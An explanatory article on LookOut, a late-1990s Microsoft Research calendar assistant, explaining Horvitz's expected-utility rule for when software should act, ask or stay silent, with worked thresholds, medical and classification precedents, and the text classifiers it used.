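# LookOut and the expected-utility decision to act, ask or stay silent

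## What LookOut was and the debate it entered

LookOut was a scheduling assistant that Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research built in the late 1990s on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Microsoft's patents illustrate the idea with an email in which Bob writes, "How about lunch on Thursday?" When the user opens the message, a calendar window appears with "Lunch with Bob" entered at noon on Thursday. The software takes "lunch" to mean about noon and treats "lunch on Thursday" as a strong sign that a message concerns scheduling (Horvitz and Jacobs, 2003, *Systems and methods for directing automated services for messaging and scheduling*). If the user already has something at noon, the software looks for a free slot at other reasonable lunch hours, according to a companion patent, *Learning by observing a user's activity* (Horvitz and Jacobs, 2003).

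Without LookOut the user did all of this by hand. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, the 1999 paper by Horvitz that introduced the system to researchers, says the user had to find the button or menu item that opens the calendar, search for the right day, enter the times and fill in the subject of the meeting. LookOut reduced these steps to a single interaction or to none. In the patent, Horvitz and Jacobs also assert that the number of steps led many people to use scheduling programs sparingly or not at all. They give no figures, and inventors use the background section of a patent to argue that their invention is needed, so this is weak evidence about how people behaved. It is easy to believe, though, that the steps were tedious.

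Bob's invitation is an easy case. Another message in the same patent, "Good luck, Bob, on your new venture," doesn't call for a calendar, and opening one would be a nuisance. A program that starts work without a command has to guess what the user wants, and some of its guesses will be wrong. For each message, LookOut could therefore act, ask the user first, or stay silent. User interface researchers were publicly debating whether software should make such guesses at all.

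### Agents against direct manipulation

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland coined the term *direct manipulation* in 1982 for an already successful style of interface in which the user points at visible objects, acts on them in small reversible steps, and sees the result at once, as when dragging a file into a folder. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory worked on *software agents*, programs that learn one person's habits and interests, keep running while that person does other things, and take the initiative. The two debated twice in 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference on human factors in computing. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

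Maes argued that computer users would have to delegate, as other overloaded people do. Twenty years earlier, one person used one machine, and every file sat where that person had put it. By 1997, the screen was a window onto a network that other people were constantly changing, many users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. Kasbah, one of her group's projects, let people hand over the sale of a second-hand CD with instructions to ask $12, accept no less than $9, take two months, and drop the price only near the end. Maes said a better interface would not remove the wish to delegate, since she would not fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

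Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He held that people are willing to answer for their decisions when they understand a display, feel in control of it and can predict what it will do, but may not be when they hand decisions to an "intelligent" agent. ACM's (1997) publicity before the March debate made a related point, that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Shneiderman also doubted that agents could match the human eye. His group had plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Unexpected lines appeared in the plot, and the researchers suspected a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that all of them were narcotics cases from a single county, brought in on the same day. Shneiderman argued that nobody could have programmed an agent to anticipate such a pattern.

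His closing plea is the part of the debate that applies most strongly to LookOut. He asked researchers to stop arguing over whose system was friendlier and to report on real users doing real tasks, through controlled experiments, usability studies or plain observation.

By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than its billing suggested. Maes said that agents and direct manipulation were complementary, that an agent is no substitute for a good interface, and that users must be able to bypass it. She had also chosen problems where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software so long as it stayed "below the table," like the controls that adjust a car engine while the driver steps on the gas. Someone in the audience asked whether the two approaches would fuse, and Maes had already sketched one way to combine them: Shneiderman's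 visual film browser, with an agent that highlights the regions likely to interest the user. They still disagreed about whether software may openly start something the user has not requested, which is what LookOut did.

Maes's laboratory had already built a program that did so for calendars. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, described an agent that watches how a person answers meeting invitations and predicts the answer to a new one from the most similar past cases. They tested it on simulated meetings for a hypothetical group of eight people, with most of the details drawn from real ones. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, gave the agent two confidence thresholds. The agent offers a suggestion when its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold and acts without approval when it is above the higher "do-it" threshold.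 The user sets both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and can require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse.

The choice between acting, asking and staying silent is older than LookOut, but the MIT design had no principled way to set its thresholds. Its confidence score measured how closely a new situation resembled old ones, not the probability that the prediction was right, and users had to find workable settings by trial and error. Horvitz added a way to calculate the thresholds from the probability that help is welcome and the value to the user of each kind of success or mistake.

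Horvitz opened his paper with the debate but did not take a side. He wrote that designers should not build elaborate reasoning machinery to patch a bad interface, or limit themselves to direct manipulation where automation would save real effort. He criticized existing agents for guessing badly about what users wanted, taking too little account of the costs and benefits of acting, choosing poor moments to act, and giving people too few chances to steer the service or repair its results. The paper's twelve design principles respond to these faults.

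The combination Horvitz wanted is called *mixed-initiative*, meaning that the person and the system can each start a step toward the person's goal. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Hearst, Allen and colleagues), a group of short essays in a 1999 issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, defines it as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. In his contribution to that group, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, Horvitz (1999) again proposed combining direct control with automation. Scheduling was a convenient place to try this because Outlook was already largely a direct-manipulation program. LookOut could add its guesses and leave the calendar available for ordinary use.

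### LookOut as the user met it

The LookOut icon was always in the system tray, the strip of icons at the edge of the Windows desktop. In manual mode, LookOut did nothing until the user clicked the icon. It then analyzed the open message, tried to work out the date and time of the event, opened the calendar, and filled in an appointment form for the user to correct and save. The user could hold the cursor over the icon to see the guess before committing to it. A menu also let the user organize a meeting or schedule from any text on the clipboard, not just email.

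In manual mode, LookOut could optionally put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would have stepped in had the user allowed it. A cautious user could compare the check marks with what he or she actually wanted for a while before deciding whether to switch on the automation. The MIT agent could also show its predictions without carrying them out, though its two thresholds offered nothing quite as gentle.

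In its basic automated mode, LookOut opened Outlook's windows and filled in the fields without waiting for a click. It asked any questions in an ordinary dialog box.

In the remaining mode, an animated character from Microsoft's MS Agent software appeared on the screen and spoke through a text-to-speech system. Speech recognition from Microsoft Research picked up the answers, so the user needed neither mouse nor keyboard. Horvitz wanted the character to behave like a courteous butler who knows when to get out of the way. When LookOut thought it very likely that the user needed help, the character announced that it had a calendar view ready or had created a tentative appointment, and then displayed it. When LookOut's estimate was lower, the character asked whether the user would like to see the calendar or schedule something. It took "yeah," "sure" or "do it" as consent, and after "nah" or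 "go away" it nodded and vanished. If the user didn't reply, it waited for a time that depended on how probable LookOut judged the need to be, then made an apologetic gesture and left. An "uh" or a "hmmm" made it wait longer.

LookOut's talking character was an odd choice given the debate, since it was the one feature that neither debater had defended. Shneiderman had argued that human-like interfaces mislead designers and deceive users, and had cited Microsoft Bob, a "social" interface, as a failed product. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were mostly invisible. But the character was optional, and the decision between acting, asking and staying silent works the same way whether the question comes from a cartoon or a dialog box.

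In every mode, even when it was most confident, LookOut went no further than drafting an appointment and leaving the user to refine and save it. The patent's example, in which "Lunch with Bob" goes straight into the calendar, goes a little further than the prototype Horvitz described. An unwanted draft distracted the user for a moment and took one click to close, so LookOut was the kind of application Maes had recommended for agents, one where mistakes do little harm.

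### The people and the dates

Horvitz led the project. Andy Jacobs, listed on the patents as Andrew W. Jacobs, was the main software engineer. John Platt developed the text-classification method that LookOut used to distinguish scheduling messages from others, and Mehran Sahami helped with earlier studies of a different, Bayesian classifier. Horvitz also thanked several people, including Bill Gates, for feedback.

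The public saw LookOut before most researchers had read about it. Microsoft featured Horvitz and the system in a national television commercial, which the company dates to 1998. Horvitz's web pages give two dates, summer 1998 and January 1999, perhaps because there were separate broadcasts. Microsoft Research's *Lookout System* (1998), the page that accompanies the film, presents it as both a demonstration of several of the system's abilities and a statement of Horvitz's hopes for where such software might go. The commercial shows that a working demonstration existed, but not how often LookOut guessed right.

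On April 20, 1999, Horvitz and Jacobs filed the two patent applications that contain the Bob example, along with a related application on using decision theory to guide automated action. They list the published Shneiderman–Maes debate among the references in one of the first two. Horvitz presented the system and its principles at CHI in Pittsburgh that May. The patent office granted the two applications with the Bob example in 2003.

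Horvitz called LookOut a prototype and a testbed, and he built it to study how automation could be added to an ordinary program. Microsoft Research still grouped it with research systems in 2001, when an internal video featured it beside other projects on attention and notification. The video was released publicly in 2020 and is described on the company's page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut was not a widely sold product with millions of users, so the usage data that such a product would produce is unlikely to exist.

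### Goals, probabilities and utilities

Horvitz's method for choosing among the three options uses a few ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain.

The *goal* is what the user wants at that moment. LookOut considered only one, to see the calendar or schedule something. It could not observe the goal directly, so it relied on *evidence*, mainly the header, subject and text of the open message. From this evidence it computed an *inferred probability*, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the user was to have the goal. Bob's lunch invitation should get a high number and the good-luck message a low one.

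A *utility*, also a number from 0 to 1, expresses how good an outcome is for the user. Drafting an appointment when the user wants one is a good outcome, and so is staying silent when the user wants nothing. Interrupting the user's reading with an unwanted window is worse, and so is staying silent when the user would have welcomed help, though these two failures need not be equally bad.

*Expected utility* is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LookOut estimates a 0.7 probability that a draft would be welcome, and that a welcome draft is worth 1 and an unwelcome one 0.2. Over ten such messages, acting would produce seven drafts worth 1 and three worth 0.2, so its expected utility is the average, 0.76. The rule is to choose whichever of acting, asking and staying silent has the highest expected utility.

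The probability alone therefore does not determine what LookOut should do. If one person hates interruptions and another hates typing in appointments, LookOut should stay silent for the first and open the calendar for the second, even if it assigns the same message a probability of 0.7 for both.

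## The decision rule: when to act, ask or stay silent

Horvitz started with the two simplest options, acting and doing nothing. The user either wants the service or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz wrote A for taking the action and ¬A for not taking it, G for a user who has the goal and ¬G for one who lacks it, and gave each outcome a utility:

- u(A,G) is the value of acting when the user wants the service. "Lunch with Bob" appears, and the user saves it.
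- u(A,¬G) is the value of acting when the user doesn't want it, a false positive. A calendar window covers the message.
- u(¬A,G) is the value of doing nothing when the user wanted help, a false negative. The user clicks the LookOut icon or opens the calendar by hand.
- u(¬A,¬G) is the value of doing nothing for a user who wants nothing.

LookOut chooses between A and ¬A on the strength of the inferred probability, written p(G|E) and shortened to p below. The expected utility of acting is

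eu(A|E) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

and the expected utility of doing nothing is

eu(¬A|E) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Each equation is a straight line when plotted against p. The line for acting rises from u(A,¬G) at p = 0, where the user certainly doesn't want help, to u(A,G) at p = 1, where the user certainly does. The line for silence normally falls from u(¬A,¬G) to u(¬A,G).

### The threshold between acting and silence

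The two lines cross at a single probability, which Horvitz called p*. Below p* silence has the higher expected utility, and above it acting does. Horvitz explained that one finds p* by setting the two expressions equal and solving for the probability, and left the algebra to the reader. Collecting terms gives

p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The left side is the benefit of helping someone who wants help, multiplied by the chance that this is such a person. The right side is the harm of bothering someone who doesn't, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for p gives

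p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

or, with H for the harm and B for the benefit, p* = H / (H + B).

p* depends only on the ratio of H to B. If an unwanted window is exactly as bad as a missed chance to help, p* is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, p* is 0.9. If it does no harm, p* is 0 and the program should always act. Nobody has to decide whether a welcome draft is worth more than being left in peace, because LookOut never chooses between those two outcomes. The first is possible only if the person wants help and the second only if they don't, and LookOut has only an estimate of which is true.

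The formula depends on the service being useful. If users would rather enter an appointment themselves than correct LookOut's draft, B is negative, and LookOut should stay silent whatever the probability.

Horvitz's paper gives no numerical utilities, so the ones in this table are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The bottom row is for asking.

| | User wants the service (G) | User does not (¬G) |
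|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.3 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Silence gets 0.4 in the first column because the user can still schedule the lunch, only more slowly. With the top two rows alone, H is 0.7 and B is 0.6, so p* = 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. A program that can't ask should open the calendar whenever it puts the probability above 54%.

### Adding the question

Horvitz added the dialog as one more line on the same graph, with two more utilities, u(D,G) for asking a user who wants the service and u(D,¬G) for asking one who doesn't:

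eu(D|E) = p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

Horvitz expected asking to rank between acting and staying silent in both cases. A needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, and a user who wants the draft would usually rather have it immediately than answer a question first. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, starting above it on the left and ending below it on the right.

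Each new threshold comes from the same algebra as p*, applied to a pair of neighboring options. Silence gives way to asking at

[u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

and asking gives way to acting at

[u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]}

With the invented utilities, the silence/ask threshold is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.42) = 0.4, and the ask/act threshold is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7. The expected utilities at a few probabilities show the best option changing:

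| p(G\|E) | Act | Stay silent | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.74 | Stay silent |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Silent or ask |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.78 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.79 | Ask or act |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.81 | Act |

At a probability of 0.6, a program without the dialog would act, because acting has an expected utility of 0.72 and staying silent has 0.64. A program with the dialog would ask, which raises the expected utility to 0.78. Asking helps most at p*, the probability at which acting and staying silent have equal expected utility, where it adds about 0.10.

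Horvitz and Jacobs use the values 0.4 and 0.7 to illustrate the two thresholds in the scheduling patent, and their example of a message that makes the software ask is one at 0.6. The same numbers appear in a companion patent, Horvitz (2003), *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, which extends the method to other jobs, such as forwarding messages and extracting contact details. The companion patent also allows for more than three options. A fourth option would add another line to the graph, and the program would still pick whichever line is highest.

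The patents' descriptions are more reliable than the wording of their claims. Claim 1 of the scheduling patent lists the options as inaction, automatic action and suggested action, with the thresholds between them in that order. A program that followed it literally would act without permission at 0.6 and ask for permission at 0.9, which makes no sense. Claim 10 of the companion patent has the same order. Both descriptions, like the 1999 paper, put asking in the middle.

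Sorting messages into three groups by threshold discards how close each message is to a threshold. In one version of the design, Horvitz and Jacobs used some of this information in the mode with the animated character. The character was to speak and gesture more humbly if the probability was only just above a threshold, and more confidently if it was well above.

### When asking is never worth it

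Suppose the dialog is more of a nuisance than the table assumes, so that both of its utilities fall by 0.12, to 0.70 and 0.60. The formulas now put the silence/ask threshold at 0.57 and the ask/act threshold at 0.50. Because the thresholds are in reverse order, asking is never the best choice. Even at p*, a question is worth about 0.65, while acting and silence are both worth about 0.68. The program should therefore go back to the single threshold of 0.54. If it kept both thresholds, it would be told both to act and to stay silent for every message between 0.50 and 0.57.

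The general test is to compare the question with the other two options at p*. An asking band exists if

p* × u(D,G) + (1 − p*) × u(D,¬G) > p* × u(A,G) + (1 − p*) × u(A,¬G)

This test is exact as long as asking is no better than acting when the user wants the service, and no better than silence when the user doesn't. The dialog line is then no higher than the best alternative at either end of the graph. Because all the lines are straight, if the dialog line rises above the others anywhere, it does so where they cross.

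The condition is easier to use in terms of costs. Let a be what a question costs a user who wanted the service, u(A,G) − u(D,G), and let b be what it costs a user who didn't, u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G). The inequality then reduces to

a/B + b/H < 1

In the worked example this comes to 0.18/0.6 + 0.28/0.7 = 0.7, so asking is the best choice over some range of probabilities. With the more annoying dialog it comes to 1.07, so asking is never best. A question is sometimes worth asking if it loses 40% as much utility as each of the mistakes it could prevent, but never if it loses 60% as much. This is one reason the design of the dialog matters. A box that the user can dismiss with a "nah" allows a wide range in which asking is best, while one that freezes the email program until the user answers may leave none.

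### How the situation moves the thresholds

The utilities can change even when the message doesn't. In one of Horvitz's examples, u(A,¬G) rises on a larger screen because an unwanted appointment window covers less of what the user is reading. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the ask/act threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.55, and LookOut would open the calendar for a message at 0.6 without asking. The silence/ask threshold stays at 0.4 because it doesn't depend on the value of acting.

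Deep concentration on another task has the opposite effect, because an unwanted window then does more damage. Lowering u(A,¬G) to 0.1 raises the ask/act threshold to about 0.78. Horvitz applied this only to unwanted action, but a question also breaks concentration. If u(D,¬G) falls by 0.1 as well, the silence/ask threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.48 and the ask/act threshold is about 0.74. LookOut would then stay silent on a message with a goal probability of 0.45 instead of asking.

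Horvitz's remaining example is a user in a hurry, for whom missed help is worse, so u(¬A,G) falls and p* falls with it. When LookOut can also ask a question, the effect depends on the utility of asking too. Reducing u(¬A,G) from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the silence/ask threshold to 0.31 and leaves the ask/act threshold unchanged. But a hurried user probably also minds answering a question before getting the draft. If u(D,G) drops by 0.1 as well, the thresholds become 0.35 and 0.60, so LookOut both asks and acts at lower probabilities than it would for a user who isn't in a hurry.

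Horvitz used the user's screen, concentration and hurry to illustrate how p* can move. He did not claim that the prototype measured any of them. The arithmetic is sound, but a program using it would have to detect that its user was concentrating and then determine how much that should change the utilities.

### Who sets the numbers

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them, and the program would recalculate the thresholds, or they could enter the two threshold probabilities directly.

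The patents give reasons for doing the latter. Horvitz and Jacobs imagine one user who is suspicious of automatic scheduling and allows it only above 90%, and another who has come to trust it, is tired of confirming suggestions, and sets 70%. Horvitz describes the suspicious user as intolerant of wrong guesses. The patents report no data on what settings real users chose.

Horvitz pointed out that a user who sets a threshold, such as 90%, also implies a set of utilities, whether or not they have thought about them. These are simplest to work out if we assume that a question causes the same small annoyance, k, whether or not the user wanted help. If B is how bad a missed chance to help is and H is how bad an unwanted appointment is, the silence/ask threshold is k/B and the ask/act threshold is 1 − k/H. Someone who sets these at 0.4 and 0.7 is acting as if a missed chance to help were 2.5 times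 as bad as a question, and an unwanted appointment about 3.3 times as bad. The suspicious user's 90% implies that an unwanted appointment is ten times as bad as a question. A user who saw this might well reconsider, since an unwanted draft in LookOut took one click to close.

Any pair of thresholds fits many sets of utilities, provided the lower threshold is the one for asking. The invented utilities in the table, under which a question lowers utility by 0.18 for one user and 0.28 for another, give the same thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 as the equal-annoyance version. A user who enters thresholds therefore gives the program less information than one who enters utilities. The program can apply those thresholds today, but it can't calculate how far to move them when the screen gets larger. Horvitz and Jacobs therefore present decision theory as the way to get thresholds that change with the context.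 Setting thresholds by hand is easier, but they stay fixed until someone changes them.

### Earlier rules of the same shape

Doctors had used a rule like this since the 1970s. A physician who suspects a disease can treat it, leave it alone or order a test, much as LookOut could act, stay silent or ask. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer first described a threshold between treating and not treating in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the test and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without further tests above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between.

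Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the original treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), which is p* rearranged. Here B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In their review of the method's use for tuberculosis, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) write the threshold using four utilities that correspond one for one to Horvitz's.

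Horvitz assigned the utilities of asking directly, whereas Pauker and Kassirer calculated the value of a medical test from its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Asking the user is also a test, with the answer as its result. If the answer is always right and asking causes no annoyance or delay, their formulas put the lower threshold at 0 and the upper one at 1, which means LookOut should always ask. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* also includes the cost and harm of the test, and for a perfect test its thresholds reduce to k/B and 1 − k/H, the same as for a user who finds every question equally annoying. So if the user always answers correctly, annoyance and delay are the only reasons for LookOut to stay silent or act without asking.

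Users sometimes answer incorrectly, which lowers the value of asking and leads LookOut to decide for itself in more cases. Suppose one in ten users who want the calendar dismisses the question by reflex, and everything else stays as in the worked example. The value of asking users who want the calendar drops from 0.82 to 0.76, and the asking band narrows from 0.40–0.70 to about 0.44–0.64.

Context also moves the thresholds in medicine. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study by Boyles and colleagues, who showed clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. They asked whether the clinicians would treat, test or do neither, and derived thresholds from the replies. For a stable hospital patient with suspected tuberculosis outside the brain, testing made sense when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable one, the range was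 0.08% to 23%, and above that the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. Delay could kill the unstable patient, so the threshold for treating fell, as p* does for a user in a hurry.

The other precedent is from pattern recognition, the field behind LookOut's text classifier. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits C. K. Chow with introducing, in 1970, a classifier that may decline to classify a case, for a fixed penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) contains a simple version for two classes, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and c for declining. The classifier answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, "no" if it is below c, and declines in between. If c is 0.2, it declines when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

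Chow's rule is a special case of the act, ask or stay silent calculation. If both kinds of mistake cost 1 and a question always costs c, so that B and H are 1 and a and b are c, the two thresholds are c and 1 − c. The condition for an asking band becomes 2c < 1, so declining is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as a mistake. Horvitz's version allows the two mistakes to differ in cost, which matters for an assistant because people rarely mind an extra window and a missed appointment equally. Asking is also more useful than declining, because LookOut gets an answer and can finish the job, while a classifier that declines hands the case to someone else. Chow's rule is still in use, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses it to define optimal rejection.

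The "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds of Maes and Kozierok are the closest precedent in purpose, since they governed an agent that handled meetings. The agent based each prediction on the five most similar past situations, and its confidence in the prediction was

[1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)] × (n/5)

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest past situation that ended in the predicted action, d₂ is the distance to the nearest one that ended differently, n₁ and n₂ count how many of the five were close enough and fell on each side, and n is the sum of n₁ and n₂. If four close cases agree, the nearest at distance 2, and one disagrees at distance 4, the confidence is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88. Because that is a score for resemblance and not a probability, it can't go into an expected-utility formula to produce a threshold.

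Maes and Kozierok left the choice of thresholds to the user. To help, they proposed showing a graph of past predictions, right and wrong, at each level of confidence. That is a reasonable substitute for a calculation, because it lets the user compare the confidence scores with actual results. The design also accounted informally for the harm of a wrong action, through higher thresholds for actions that were hard to undo. Kozierok and Maes also suggested letting the agent answer an invitation without asking only if the meeting was far enough away. Both rules take into account how bad u(A,¬G) would be, without putting a number on it.

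It is hard to establish how far any of these rules influenced Horvitz. His 1999 paper cites a 1994 article by Maes on agents, but not Chow or Pauker and Kassirer. He did know the medical decision well. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, which he wrote with Geoffrey Rutledge for a 1991 conference and which went online in 2013, describes Protos, a program that decides whether to give an invasive treatment to a patient who may have a severe respiratory problem. The decision has the same four outcomes and a threshold called p*, but the value of treating a sick patient decays with delay, so p* changes while the program is still computing the probability. This is evidence that Horvitz's rule has a medical background, but not that he drew on Pauker and Kassirer in particular.

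### What the rule leaves out

The graph covers only one goal, so it doesn't suit a program with several quite different services. If a message might call for an appointment or for saving the sender's phone number, the program needs a probability for each, and the harm of opening the calendar depends on whether the user wanted to save the number or wanted nothing at all. The program can still choose the option with the highest expected utility, but it can't rely on two fixed thresholds.

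The rule also treats each message independently of what came before. In the worked example, LookOut asks at any probability from 0.4 to 0.7, so if its estimates are accurate, between 30% and 60% of the questions at any given probability go to people who don't want the calendar. One unwanted question is a minor annoyance, but the fifth in a morning may annoy a person much more than the first, and a fixed u(D,¬G) gives them all the same utility. The rule has no option to wait, either. Horvitz studied the timing of offers separately and suggested making the utilities depend on time or delaying the service until the user was likely to be ready.

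The two outcomes for asking don't cover a user who ignores the question, a case that the researchers behind Electric Elves, a system of office agents, soon had to deal with. The utilities also stay fixed from message to message, although evidence that raises the probability can also raise the stakes. Horvitz notes that a meeting request sent by a manager to one person is more likely than most to lead to an appointment. Missing such a request is also worse. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss a related weakness in the medical model, which assumes that the value of each outcome doesn't depend on the probability of disease.

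Medical evidence casts doubt on whether people know their own utilities. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which Basinga and colleagues asked 28 healthcare professionals in Rwanda how probable tuberculosis had to be before they would treat it. The answer was 52.5%. When the researchers calculated a threshold from the same group's estimates of the relevant harms, they got 2.8%, or 11.9% after including cost and regret. A study of 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh found a similar gap, with a stated threshold of 25% and a calculated one of 2–6%. One possible explanation, according to de Rooij and colleagues, is that clinicians mind causing a death by treating more than allowing one by not treating, a difference the formula leaves out unless someone adds it. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the threshold model is not widely used in clinical practice, and they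 attribute this to the gap between its thresholds and the ones doctors use.

LookOut let users set either utilities or thresholds. Research on how clinicians judge tuberculosis drugs gives good reason to expect that the program would often behave differently depending on which method the same person used, though it would be a stretch to assume that people misjudge pop-up windows in the same way. Neither version would be obviously right. The calculated thresholds follow from what people say about the outcomes, while the intuitive ones may include feelings about being interfered with that nobody thought to list.

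Finally, the thresholds are only as reliable as the probability estimates that LookOut compares with them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proves that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each class, with supporting results on remote-sensing images. Small errors near a threshold do little harm. If the true probability is 0.72 and LookOut estimates 0.68, it asks when it should have acted, and in the worked example the user loses about 0.01 of expected utility. Large errors can do much more harm. If LookOut estimates 0.8 for a message whose true probability is 0.2, it brings up an appointment form with an expected utility of 0.44, when staying silent would have had an expected utility of 0.88.

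## What LookOut learned from watching people read email

Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated p(G|E), the probability that the user wanted the calendar. It used a text classifier, a program that learns to sort documents from examples people have already sorted. Researchers mostly used such programs to label documents by topic, but Horvitz defined his two categories by what the reader would want next. One was "User will wish to schedule or review a calendar for this email," and the other was its opposite.

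A reader's wishes are harder to predict than a message's topic. Two people can open the same announcement of a departmental meeting, and only one may plan to go. A program that looks only at the text can't predict both readers' wishes correctly. It can only estimate how often messages like this one lead people to the calendar, which is the estimate the decision rule needs.

### From words to a score

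LookOut started with about 1,000 training messages, 500 relevant to the calendar and 500 not. Horvitz does not report whose mail it was or who sorted it. If the messages came from colleagues at Microsoft, the classifier learned how people at one software company arrange meetings.

The classifier checks a message against a fixed list of features. In the research on which Horvitz drew, Dumais, Platt and colleagues (1998), in *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization*, recorded only whether a word occurred in a document, ignoring how many times. To choose the words, they calculated the mutual information between each word x and the category c:

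MI(x, c) = Σ P(x, c) × log [P(x, c) / (P(x) × P(c))]

The sum covers the four combinations of word present or absent and document in or out of the category. A word scores zero if it is equally common inside and outside the category, and high if it appears mostly on one side. Dumais and colleagues kept the 300 highest-scoring words for the method that LookOut later used.

The word "meeting" appears in both "can we set up a meeting" and "the meeting went well," but only the first calls for a calendar. Because single words miss such differences, Horvitz and Jacobs added phrases by hand, such as "get lunch," "let's meet" and "get together." They also added broader features, such as whether the message names a day or mentions a time, and combinations, such as a time together with the word "at." Their patent also lists the length of the message, the number of recipients, the user's first name at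 the top, and the use of future or past tense. The prototype may not have used all of these, since a patent covers what an invention might include. The 1999 paper says only that the features were specific to the task.

The evidence on whether added phrases help is mixed. When Dumais and colleagues added names, dates and noun phrases extracted automatically from news stories, the accuracy of their best method fell by 0.2%. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a 1999 conference paper that went online later, describes Priorities, a sister program that ranked email by urgency. It reports that hand-picked phrases can improve classification significantly, and cites work on junk mail in support. Both results make sense if the gain comes from a person's knowledge of the task, but neither group tested this on scheduling messages.

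### Two ways to weigh the words

Horvitz tried a naive Bayes classifier early on. It starts with the share of messages that are relevant and adjusts that estimate for each feature it finds in a message. Suppose, with invented figures, that "lunch" appears in 20% of relevant messages and 1% of the others, and that a day's name appears in 60% of relevant messages and 20% of the others. "Lunch" multiplies the odds of relevance by 20, and the day's name multiplies them by 3. If the odds start even, Bob's "How about lunch on Thursday?" has odds of 60 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

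The method is "naive" because it treats the features as independent within each category. If messages about lunch always named a day, whether or not they were relevant, "Thursday" would add nothing to "lunch," and the right odds would be 20 to 1. But the classifier would count the same evidence twice and become too confident. Dumais and colleagues note that the assumption is generally false for words in documents, but that the method works surprisingly well anyway.

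The version of LookOut in the 1999 paper used a linear support vector machine (SVM) instead, with a training method by John Platt. To picture it, treat each message as a point in a space with one dimension for every feature. The SVM looks for a flat boundary that leaves the relevant messages on one side and the irrelevant ones on the other, with the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest messages on either side. In symbols, it finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

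½‖w‖², subject to y × (w·x − b) ≥ 1 for every training message,

where x is the message's list of zeros and ones, and y is 1 for a relevant message and −1 for an irrelevant one. The width of the gap is inversely proportional to the length of w, so the smallest weights that satisfy the condition give the widest gap. Real messages seldom separate perfectly, so in practice the method allows some to fall on the wrong side and charges a penalty for each.

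Once the program has its weights, it scores a new message by adding up the weights of the features present and subtracting b. Horvitz published no weights for LookOut, but Dumais and colleagues give some for news stories about interest rates. "Prime" has a weight of 0.70, "rate" 0.67 and "dlrs," newswire shorthand for dollars, −0.71. Before b is subtracted, a story containing all three gets 0.66, while a story with only the first two gets 1.37.

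Dumais and colleagues compared the SVM with naive Bayes on 12,902 Reuters stories in 118 categories, using about three-quarters of the stories for training and the rest for testing. They measured accuracy as the average of precision (the share of stories placed in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of a category's stories that the program finds). The SVM reached 87% and naive Bayes 75.2%. On a 266 MHz Pentium II, the SVM took under two seconds to train on a category and under two milliseconds to classify a new story. Speed mattered for LookOut because it had to score each message as the user opened it.

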